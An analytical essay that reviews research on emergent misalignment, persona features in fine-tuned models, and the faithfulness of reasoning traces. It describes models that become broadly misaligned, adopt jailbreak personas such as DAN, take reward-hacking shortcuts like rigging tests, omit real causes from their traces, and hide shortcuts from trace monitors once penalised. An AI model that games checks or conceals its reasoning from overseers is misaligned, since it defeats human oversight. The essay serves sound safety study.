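The other half of the study shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require persona words in a trace. GPT-4o, which produced no trace, became broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice. If the same cause was present in o3-mini, it could have harmed that model's answers too, regardless of what its traces contained.

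### The search for features in GPT-4o

The analysis starts with the sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before its post-training. They ran the autoencoder on the chat model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, using 44 prompts such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, they computed how much its average activation rose:

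$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each, took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and adjusted the strength of each so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Adding any of the ten features that remained made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, subtracting the strongest one almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the model trained on bad legal information.

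The researchers chose these ten features for their effect on misalignment, so what the features represent is more informative than the effect itself. The one with the strongest effect, which ranked tenth by increase in activation, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen laughing about the people they shot at. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. In chats, it is most active on prompts meant to make a model break its rules, especially those that describe a new character for the model to play. When one of these character prompts and a harmless prompt are picked at random, the feature is more active on the character prompt 96 per cent of the time. When the other prompt is also meant to break the rules but doesn't describe a character, this falls to 93 per cent. The researchers named it the "toxic persona"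 feature.

They also found a reason why fine-tuning would strengthen the feature. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset became more probable, while the right answers in almost all the good-advice datasets became less probable. This comes close to directly measuring the probability of a training example given a persona, which is one term in the persona selection model.

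### A character or a style

The labels of the other nine features are more mixed. Four concern sarcasm: sarcastic advice, sarcasm in reported speech, sarcasm in fiction, and mock instructions on what not to do. One concerns understatement and another scathing reviews. The last three concern conflict in fiction, miscellaneous fiction and narration, and first-person narrative. The toxic persona arguably meets the criteria for persona structure, but first-person narrative is only a genre.

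Wang and colleagues call the three strongest sarcasm features "sarcastic personas", partly because in chats they are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. But some of the published examples ask only for a style of writing, which the assistant can provide without adopting a persona. For the feature labeled sarcasm in reported speech, the top chat examples are requests for articles, including one about a business-planning method "in a sarcastic style" and a satirical news story about shootings.

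Here too, the judge could mistake sarcasm for malice. It had a separate category for obviously satirical or absurd answers, which did not count as misaligned. But it was instructed to avoid that category for anything harmful, even if the model seemed to be joking, so a dark joke counts as misaligned.

If a character is responsible, it isn't the same one every time. Steering with different features led to different sets of bad behaviour, as did fine-tuning on different datasets, but no fine-tuned model's set matched that of any single feature. Training on obviously wrong answers activated two of the sarcasm features and produced more absurd replies, while training on subtly wrong ones activated the understatement feature. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will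 be, or whether that persona can account for everything the model does. A mixture of sarcastic, cruel and dismissive tendencies would fit the GPT-4o results at least as well as one well-defined villainous persona.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the difference between character and style more directly. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight chat model, the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and found a small subspace of directions that all four shared, then did the same for contrasts of style. The persona and style subspaces overlapped by 0.182 on a scale from 0 to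 1, so about 82 per cent of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

Removing a version of the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task of giving bad advice, which left it nothing to generalise from. The result for style also depends on which styles Nadaf compared. Formal and casual writing differ in register, and a mocking tone could lie mostly outside the directions for register and still not be a character.

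If fine-tuning works by selecting a character, the intention behind the training examples should matter. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step on the insecure version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers, but the extra push was only about 7 per cent of the push both versions shared. After 375 steps, the insecure versions gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and the educational ones gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. So the evidence for an inference about character is faint at the start of training, and in this model the early difference didn't carry through to behaviour.

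Multiple-choice questions are a better test because a choice between two letters can't express sarcasm. For *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) wrote 32 such questions, each with one decent and one harmful option. One is about whether to return a lost wallet containing 500 dollars. They steered with individual features and measured the probability of each letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 7 to 11. These features change what the model would choose, not just its manner. But a general preference for the worse option would have the same effect, even without the other traits of a character.

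### When the feature and the behaviour come apart

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad. With 5 per cent bad examples, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

The mediation reading can explain this if the persona affects answers noticeably only above some threshold. In steering experiments, stronger steering produces more misalignment, so a weakly active persona might not show in the answers to 44 prompts. Alternatively, a small rise in the feature may reflect bad examples in the training data without yet affecting the model's behavior. Either way, the feature would be a useful early warning. The same pattern appeared in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned to cheat on programming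 tests. It scored zero on the main test of misalignment, yet the feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. The cheating model was also more deceptive on other tests, which somewhat supports the idea that the feature reflects a real change in disposition.

A model can also give misaligned answers when the toxic persona feature is not very active. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and mathematics, some of it correct and some of it faulty. Within five to ten steps, some of these models gave answers that the judge scored as misaligned. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, was asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn. It suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The researchers think this is a different effect, in which the model's answers become slightly garbled and some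 happen to be nasty. An odd and hostile answer therefore isn't enough to infer a toxic persona, even in the model where they found the feature.

Retraining a misaligned model can remove nearly all of its general misalignment but leave some of its narrow habit of writing insecure code. A model misaligned by training on insecure code recovered after only 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. This fast recovery is easier to explain if the model is switching between dispositions it already has. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. If the same is true of o3-mini, the persona named in a trace could be accurate but explain only part of why the code was insecure.

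### The assistant persona feature

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop also did the most to restore good behaviour. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Every other feature that restored alignment also increased incoherence.

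The researchers call this the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on the last token of the marker that opens an assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature. It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt. When the researchers sampled replies to the same questions from the assistant and the user, it ranked ninth among the features that were more active for the assistant.

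Many of the features whose activity fell can restore alignment when added, but do little to cause misalignment when subtracted. The toxic persona feature can cause misalignment when added and restore alignment when subtracted. OpenAI concludes that misaligned persona features drive the bad behaviour while assistant features protect against it, and speculates that taking on any new persona involves suppressing the default one. That speculation fits the change in o3-mini's traces, where another name sometimes appeared in place of ChatGPT. This is the closest parallel between the traces and the features, since both show one role weakening and another strengthening.

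But the assistant features are also hard to separate from style. Several of the ten best have labels such as answers in question-and-answer text, planning advice and formal documentation. Another model described replies with the assistant persona feature added as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and those with it subtracted as creative and whimsical. Pushing the model towards the style of a consumer guide could improve its answers because consumer guides rarely recommend crimes.

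*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation for the weakened assistant. In its account, harmful fine-tuning favours a worse character and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The range of names in o3-mini's traces, from DAN to an "edgy persona", might therefore reflect difficulty maintaining any one character. A stable "bad boy" persona should keep the same traits across many prompts, and counting persona references doesn't test for this.

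### Open-weight models and web documents

OpenAI's models are closed, so other researchers have to replicate the work in open models. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and found features that respond to fictional villains, sarcasm, manipulation and cruelty. One feature in Llama is most active on DAN prompts that ask for an evil character. Removing ten such features from a single layer substantially reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it. The researchers were surprised that the ten features in Llama also became more active after training on good advice, though less so than after training on bad advice.

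They ranked features by the change at the last token before the assistant's reply. The shift was therefore present before the model began its reply, so the reply can't have caused it. For these models, this rules out the strongest form of the self-conditioning reading, in which the model's own text creates the persona state from nothing. The text could still have a smaller effect by strengthening a state that already exists.

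Another Llama feature is strongly active on prompts for AntiGPT, one of the personas that o3-mini named. But it is also active on opposites and antonyms in general, so it seems to represent the much simpler idea of doing the reverse. A researcher who saw only the AntiGPT examples might have called it a persona feature.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four models from three families. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature, which is active on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced 62 per cent misaligned answers. The worst rate from fine-tuning was 35 per cent. To check whether any strong push would do the same, the researchers also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same lists of features whose activation had risen most in fine-tuning. In the three models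 they report, these almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. How much a feature's activation rose did not predict how well it steered the model, which is another reason not to treat that rise as a measure of causal importance.

The content of the steered answers also varied. One feature in Gemma 2 produced fantasies of being worshipped, another strict rules about gender, and a third calls for mass mobilisation. The steered Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant, but sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Such notes seem to put some distance between the model and the role, so even a feature that steers strongly may produce something closer to acting than to a change of character.

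To find what kind of text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by each feature's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and blog posts with a mocking tone. Those for the sarcasm features could be about almost anything. The web documents are a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't released. A document that activates a feature also may not be one the network learned it from. It is still plausible that the features originate early in training, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors in the first available snapshot of a second model, Apertus, 1.4 per cent of the way through pre-training.

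Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But documents written by people did not produce coherent misalignment, even when the researchers rewrote them lightly and paired them with prompts. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, with 32 per cent of answers incoherent. When a model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the documents, training on those pairs produced up to about 10 per cent misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. In Gemma 3, the rate was 10 per cent for pairs based on the selected documents and 4 per cent for pairs based on random ones, so both the subject matter and the format contributed.

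Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. This would explain why a villainous reply from the assistant affects the model so much more than a villain in a web document. It also suggests checking whether o3-mini's training had attached a character such as DAN to the speaker of the final answer.

### Two models and one explanation

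The OpenAI study found the persona words in o3-mini after reinforcement learning and the features in GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Wang and colleagues write that their explanation is "also consistent with" the personas in o3-mini's traces, but they do not claim to have found the toxic persona feature in that model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted named, misaligned personas in a model's traces and measured persona features in the same model.

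| Work | Model | Persona words in traces | Persona features or directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, traces | o3-mini | DAN, AntiGPT, "bad boy" and others | None |
| Wang and colleagues, features | GPT-4o | No traces | Toxic persona and nine others |
| Arditi and Chen | Llama, Qwen | No traces | Villains, sarcasm, manipulation |
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, two Gemma models | No traces | 25 features that cause misalignment |
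| Nadaf | Qwen | No traces | Reckless against careful speaker |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Three reasoning models and one ordinary one | Working roles, such as planner | Directions for the same roles |

The closest work is by Herrmann and colleagues, but they studied working roles, in models that had not been trained on bad answers. Their directions are also open to doubt, because random directions predicted about as well whether an answer would be correct.

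Separate lines of evidence can still support one explanation. Geologists accepted that continents move without finding fossils and magnetic stripes in the same rock. The features appear in models from four developers, so it would be odd if o3-mini had nothing like them. The two lines of evidence also overlap, since o3-mini's traces mentioned DAN and the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is highly active on DAN prompts. Training with a grader that returns only a number was enough to make o3-mini broadly misaligned, and Wang and colleagues think this suggests that training drew on a representation the network already had.

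The two kinds of training also seem to work differently. With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only models became much more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. With supervised fine-tuning, safety training made no meaningful difference. The researchers hypothesize that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses. The persona could still be the same in both cases, but this difference is a reason to check. The shared names are also weak evidence, because DAN prompts are common on the web. A network that had learned from them could write "DAN" in a trace and have a feature for DAN prompts, even if the feature didn't produce the word.

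How much the words add depends on how much more likely they are on one reading than on another. Call the mediation reading of o3-mini $M$ and the narration reading $N$. If the two lines of evidence are independent given each reading, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid F, W)}{P(N \mid F, W)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(F \mid M)}{P(F \mid N)} \times \frac{P(W \mid M)}{P(W \mid N)}$$

where $F$ is the feature evidence from other models and $W$ is the persona words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readings start out equally likely, that the features are three times as likely on $M$, and that the words are 1.2 times as likely on $M$ because narration predicts them nearly as well. The features alone raise the probability of mediation to 75 per cent. Adding the words raises it only to 78 per cent.

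Even the factor of three may be too high, because the feature experiments are mostly evidence about whether a persona causes bad answers. A persona could cause o3-mini's bad answers while the "bad boy" line came from a separate habit of storytelling, and the features in GPT-4o would look the same. The reply therefore makes it more plausible that o3-mini had a misaligned persona, but gives much less reason to think that its traces were reporting one. That would require evidence that a persona state produces the persona words, which the GPT-4o experiments could not provide because GPT-4o had no reasoning trace.

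## What unfaithful reasoning traces do and do not show

Nobody has tested whether o3-mini's "bad boy" line described a real cause of its behavior, but researchers have tested traces against simpler causes. They add a cue to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and look for it in the trace. Often the trace doesn't mention it. These omissions are a good reason not to treat a trace as a complete account, but they are weaker evidence about whether a persona that a trace does mention affected the answer.

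### Omission and fabrication

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes fully faithful traces as ones that capture the model's underlying reasoning and leave out no significant part of it. This description concerns omission, where the trace leaves out a real cause. A trace can also contain a fabrication, which is a stated cause that didn't affect the answer. For example, someone who is late because they overslept, but blames traffic when the roads were clear, omits the real cause and fabricates another.

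The two failures have different rates:

$$\text{omission rate} = P(\text{not mentioned} \mid \text{cause active})$$

$$\text{fabrication rate} = P(\text{cause inactive} \mid \text{mentioned})$$

Researchers measure omission by taking cases where they know a cause was active and counting the traces that don't mention it. With a "bad boy" line, the risk is fabrication, because the trace already mentions the persona. To measure that, researchers would have to start from traces that mention a cause and count those in which it had no effect.

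We can infer very little about one rate from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona state shapes 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and that the traces for 10 of those 100 mention a persona. The omission rate is 90 per cent. If none of the other 900 traces mentions a persona, all 10 mentions are true and the fabrication rate is zero. If 40 of them do, 40 of the 50 mentions are false and the fabrication rate is 80 per cent, while the omission rate is still 90 per cent.

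### A professor and a maverick

The standard test adds a hint to a question. Suppose someone asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. They ask again, adding that a Stanford astronomy professor believes the answer is Mars, and the model answers Mars. Its trace reads: "I'll be the maverick here. Jupiter is mostly cloud, so its spin hardly counts. Mars it is."

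If the result is repeatable, the professor's opinion changed the answer, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The trace doesn't mention that opinion. The remark about clouds is probably a fabrication, since the model had the same knowledge of Jupiter in the first run and chose Jupiter anyway. Hint tests therefore provide some indirect evidence of fabrication, because a reason given in place of the real cause is suspect.

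The maverick's role is harder to judge because the experiment varied only the professor. The hint might have activated a contrarian character, which then produced both the opening line and the wrong answer. The model might instead have deferred to the professor, with the opening line having no effect on the answer. Or the word "maverick", once written, might have made an odd answer more probable. These are the mediation, narration and self-conditioning readings, and the test counts one omission under each. Repeating it on thousands of questions would give a more precise omission rate but would not test whether the maverick affected the answers.

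The scoring also excludes the cases in which a fabrication would be easiest to see. Suppose the model had answered Mars without any hint, then gave the same answer with the hint and credited the professor. It would be citing a cause that its answer didn't need. Like most work of this kind, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) scores a trace only if the hint changed the answer, so it excludes such cases.

### How often traces mention a hint

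The method is older than reasoning models. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models followed a bias planted in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning it in their step-by-step explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut explanations short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that how much the answer depended on the explanation varied greatly by task.

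In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting such hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

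Young's March 2026 study extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. It used 498 multiple-choice questions, some from a general exam covering 57 subjects and the rest from graduate-level science problems. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer, picked at random. If a model switched to that answer, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace depended on the hint.

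The judge's answer was yes in 69.7 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation, and two 32-billion-parameter models differed by nearly 25 percentage points.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. An omission rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so a single figure for "how faithful traces are" doesn't mean much.

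Young also scored the same traces with a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent a trace to a panel of three other models only if it found none.

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
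| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap for the professor is the most useful result here for interpreting persona words. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the professor, include a promise to work the problem out independently, and then end with the professor's answer. The count of persona references in o3-mini's traces used the looser standard, which requires only a mention. Even the stricter judge read only the text, so it could identify the reasons given in a trace but not what the network used.

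Some of the apparent omissions may not be real. Almost any edit to a prompt can change an undecided model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It moves the target to the top of the list of options without adding any text, and it produced only 186 switches to the target in 5,976 runs. If the reminder of an earlier answer produced as many accidental switches, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and omitting the hint from those traces would have been correct.

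Models acknowledged hints about breaking rules most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Models seem more likely to comment on misconduct in their traces. If so, a model is more likely to mention a bad persona it has than a mild one. However, a model may also be more likely to write about a bad persona even without having one, because people have written a great deal about the sort of person who breaks rules.

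A trace is still a better place to look than a final answer. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt called only for a choice of option, so there was little reason to mention a hint in the answer.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

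Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University thinks it is a mistake to call these texts reasoning. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that models do better when they write such text before answering. But they deny that the text gives a reader any insight into how the model reached its answer, and they argue that treating it as thought creates false confidence and leads to fruitless research.

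Their best evidence comes from mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find a route through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each line of a trace records a square, the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left. A program can check every line against the algorithm's rules, whereas natural-language traces have no agreed standard of correctness.

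Models trained on correct traces often found a correct route after writing an invalid trace. Models trained with each maze paired with a different maze's trace did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on kinds of maze that they hadn't seen in training. Reinforcement learning improved the routes without making the traces more valid. Trace length also had little to do with how hard the maze was.

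This shows that a model can learn to benefit from writing text unrelated to the problem, but not that every model ignores the content of its traces. In the models trained on mismatched traces, training did not reward using the content, since it never helped. A model trained on relevant traces might use their content heavily. Testing that would require a different experiment, such as swapping one of the model's traces just before it answers.

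Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper in which a model could use strings of dots in place of readable steps. The article also quotes Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to produce faithful traces. Traces are also readable partly because developers wanted them to be. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to reduce the mixing of English and Chinese that an earlier version had picked up from reinforcement learning alone.

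Their discussion of the word "aha" is the part most relevant to persona words. DeepSeek's researchers were impressed when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" because their internal state has changed, but a model has no such state, and the next pass through the network differs from the last only in having one more token as input.

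Writing "aha" only adds one token and does not put the network into a special hidden state. But the network computes activations before it writes "aha", and those activations could already represent that a line of attack has worked. If so, the word would reflect a real internal state. The phrase "bad boy persona" could also reflect one. In Arditi and Chen's fine-tuned models, features for villains and cruelty were more active before the reply began. The "aha" argument doesn't rule out that a state like that produces the words, which would have to be tested by measurement.

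Kambhampati's working hypothesis, as he told Quanta Magazine, is that a trace fills the model's context with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words barely matter, although related ones may help. By that logic, a mumbled "bad boy" could help the model retrieve the kind of thing a bad boy would say. This hypothesis is close to the self-conditioning reading and doesn't support the narration reading, since it doesn't require the model to have thoughts.

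### Replies from the other side

One objection to the sceptical results is that they come from models that are outdated or were never in general use. The maze models have half a billion parameters and never learned a human language. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that an Apple study critical of AI reasoning reflected a training quirk that is absent from models since GPT-5.5. All the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest systems.

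The newer models in Young's study offer some support. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B. But this reply also weakens the evidence for personas, because the "bad boy" line came from a version of o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. If the maze results can be set aside because the models were old and small, then o3-mini's reasons for naming a persona may not apply to current models either.

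The other reply is that on hard tasks, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer. For example, a calculation might have 200 steps, each using the result of the one before. A network has a fixed number of layers, often several dozen, so it can't do 200 steps in sequence in a single pass. If it writes each result down, the next pass can start from there. Dots can't replace these written results, because they allow more parallel computation but record no result. When the model depends on the written steps in this way, the trace has to contain at least some of the information it used, although perhaps not in a form that people can read.

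It is hard to know which tasks need written working. The models trained on mismatched traces found paths through large mazes without it, even though that task seems to require it.

Even where the reply is correct, it applies only to intermediate results, and a persona line is rarely one of those. A model doesn't need to write "I have a bad boy persona" to recommend the wrong brake fluid, because no later step uses a number from that line. The need for written steps could therefore guarantee that a model's arithmetic is genuine without guaranteeing the same for a remark about its character in the same trace.

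In one case, a persona line might carry information that the network could not get elsewhere. Suppose a model is evenly split between answering as ChatGPT and answering as DAN. The network computes the two probabilities, but a separate program picks the next token, and the result exists only in the text. If the trace reads "I'll answer as DAN", every later token can follow from that choice, as it could from a written intermediate result. However, the model could also leave the choice until the first word of its answer.

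A trace can also be useful without being a faithful account. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used GPT-4o to detect cheating by a reasoning model on programming tasks, and GPT-4o caught far more of it when it could read the traces than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The paper leaves open whether traces are fully faithful, but concludes that they are "not devoid of signal". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also recommends monitoring traces for an intent to misbehave, while warning that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. Persona words could be a useful warning sign. If a bad habit from training triggers both the bad answers and the persona words, the words still predict bad answers, even though no persona caused those answers.

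### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described how that alarm can fail. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack, or shortcut, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as rigging the test that checks the code.

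Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over its course, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

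The model's wording also seems to have changed more than its disclosures did. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 per cent rise in signs of shortcuts. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. That fall of a tenth can't account for the 61 per cent fall in the vocabulary. The model probably went on disclosing most shortcuts, but in fewer or blander words. Someone who searched the traces for particular terms would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had become more common.

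Penalising a model's final output can also have this effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on LessWrong, describes a task that could not be solved honestly because a random number had been added to the correct answer. To succeed, the model had to read the expected answer from the file that checked its work, or alter that file. In some runs, the researchers penalised the model for using the phrase "ground truth" in its output. In others, a judge that never saw the trace checked whether the output mentioned reading the file, and the researchers penalised the model if it did.

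*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising the final output also changed the reasoning traces. In its examples from late in training, the model goes back to the problem without mentioning the checking file. In the runs that penalised the phrase, the model usually called the ground truth the "answer" in its trace instead. The same network writes the trace and the output, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other.

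Developers of chat models routinely train them not to answer as DAN. If that training spreads to reasoning traces in the same way, persona words could disappear from a model's traces even though nobody had penalised a trace. The persona itself could also disappear, as developers would hope, but the traces would look the same whether it did or not.

### When persona words are missing

Missing words are evidence against a persona only to the extent that a persona would have produced them. Let $p$ be the probability of a persona state before anyone reads the trace, and let $s$ be the probability that such a state leads to persona words. If, for simplicity, models without the state never write the words, then

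$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{no words}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

The same formula applies to shortcuts, and it shows that a trace that mentions none was still informative after the penalty, though less so than before. In Google's figures, $s$ fell from 88.8 per cent at the start of the run to 63.6 per cent at the end. If one answer in five involves a shortcut, a trace that mentions none lowers the probability of one from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent at the start, and to about 8 per cent at the end.

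No one has measured $s$ for personas, but it is probably low. The retrained o3-mini was broadly misaligned, yet its traces mentioned another role only occasionally. If a persona did cause its bad answers, most of the traces did not mention it. With $s$ at 5 per cent, a trace without persona words lowers the probability of a persona state only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent, and even several such traces are very weak evidence against one.

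Several things could push $s$ even lower in current models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which leaves fewer places for a persona to show. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their traces. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw traces, and that OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the trace with its 2026 geometry proof. An editor summarizing a proof would have no reason to keep persona words such as "bad boy".

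Comparisons between models are more informative than single traces. Some o3-mini models were rewarded for good advice and others for bad advice, with no known penalty on the traces of either group. The gap in persona mentions is therefore unlikely to exist because one group kept such words out of its traces better than the other.

The absence of persona words from a trace is most useful as evidence when researchers can check for the persona in another way. If a model gave harmful answers while a persona direction was strongly active, but its traces never named a character, that would show that the words aren't needed for the behaviour. Counting such traces would also give the first real estimate of $s$.

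## Explanations written after the decision

A model's answer may already be fixed before it writes the first word of its reasoning trace, even though the trace comes before the answer in the text. Reasoning text that the model then writes to support that answer is called post-hoc rationalization. A line about a "bad boy persona" could be part of such a rationalization for a bad answer.

The definition concerns both order and cause. The answer comes first, and it shapes the text but doesn't depend on it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) draws the contrast for models that choose actions from images. A model can write its reasoning $r$ about an input $x$ and base its decision $d$ on it, or it can decide and then write an explanation to match:

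$$\underbrace{P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid x, r)}_{\text{think, then act}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{P(d \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, d)}_{\text{decide, then explain}}$$

Both products equal $P(r, d \mid x)$ by the rules of probability, so even a very large collection of traces and answers can't show which order a model follows. The two orders differ causally. A mistake in the reasoning can spoil the decision only if the decision depends on the reasoning. Because a reasoning model always writes its trace first, an earlier decision would have to be in the activations, and researchers use probes to look for it there.

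A trace written after the model has reached an answer is a rationalization only if the model would have kept that answer whatever the working showed. For example, someone who guesses that 17 × 24 is 408 and then multiplies it out is honestly checking the guess if they would change it on getting a different result. Someone who would say 408 regardless could write the same lines. Research on human motivated reasoning similarly distinguishes reasoning to be accurate from reasoning towards a predetermined conclusion, a distinction that *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Kunda.

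A persona could also cause an early decision and then shape the trace. Suppose a prompt activates a reckless adviser persona, the network settles on a dangerous answer at once, and the trace that follows is full of swagger. The trace is a rationalization because it had no effect on the answer, but the persona caused both the decision and the swagger, as in the mediation reading. If D is the early decision, the diagram for post-hoc rationalization is W ← D → B, and a persona can cause D. An early decision therefore counts against the self-conditioning reading, since it came before the words, but it doesn't refute the mediation reading.

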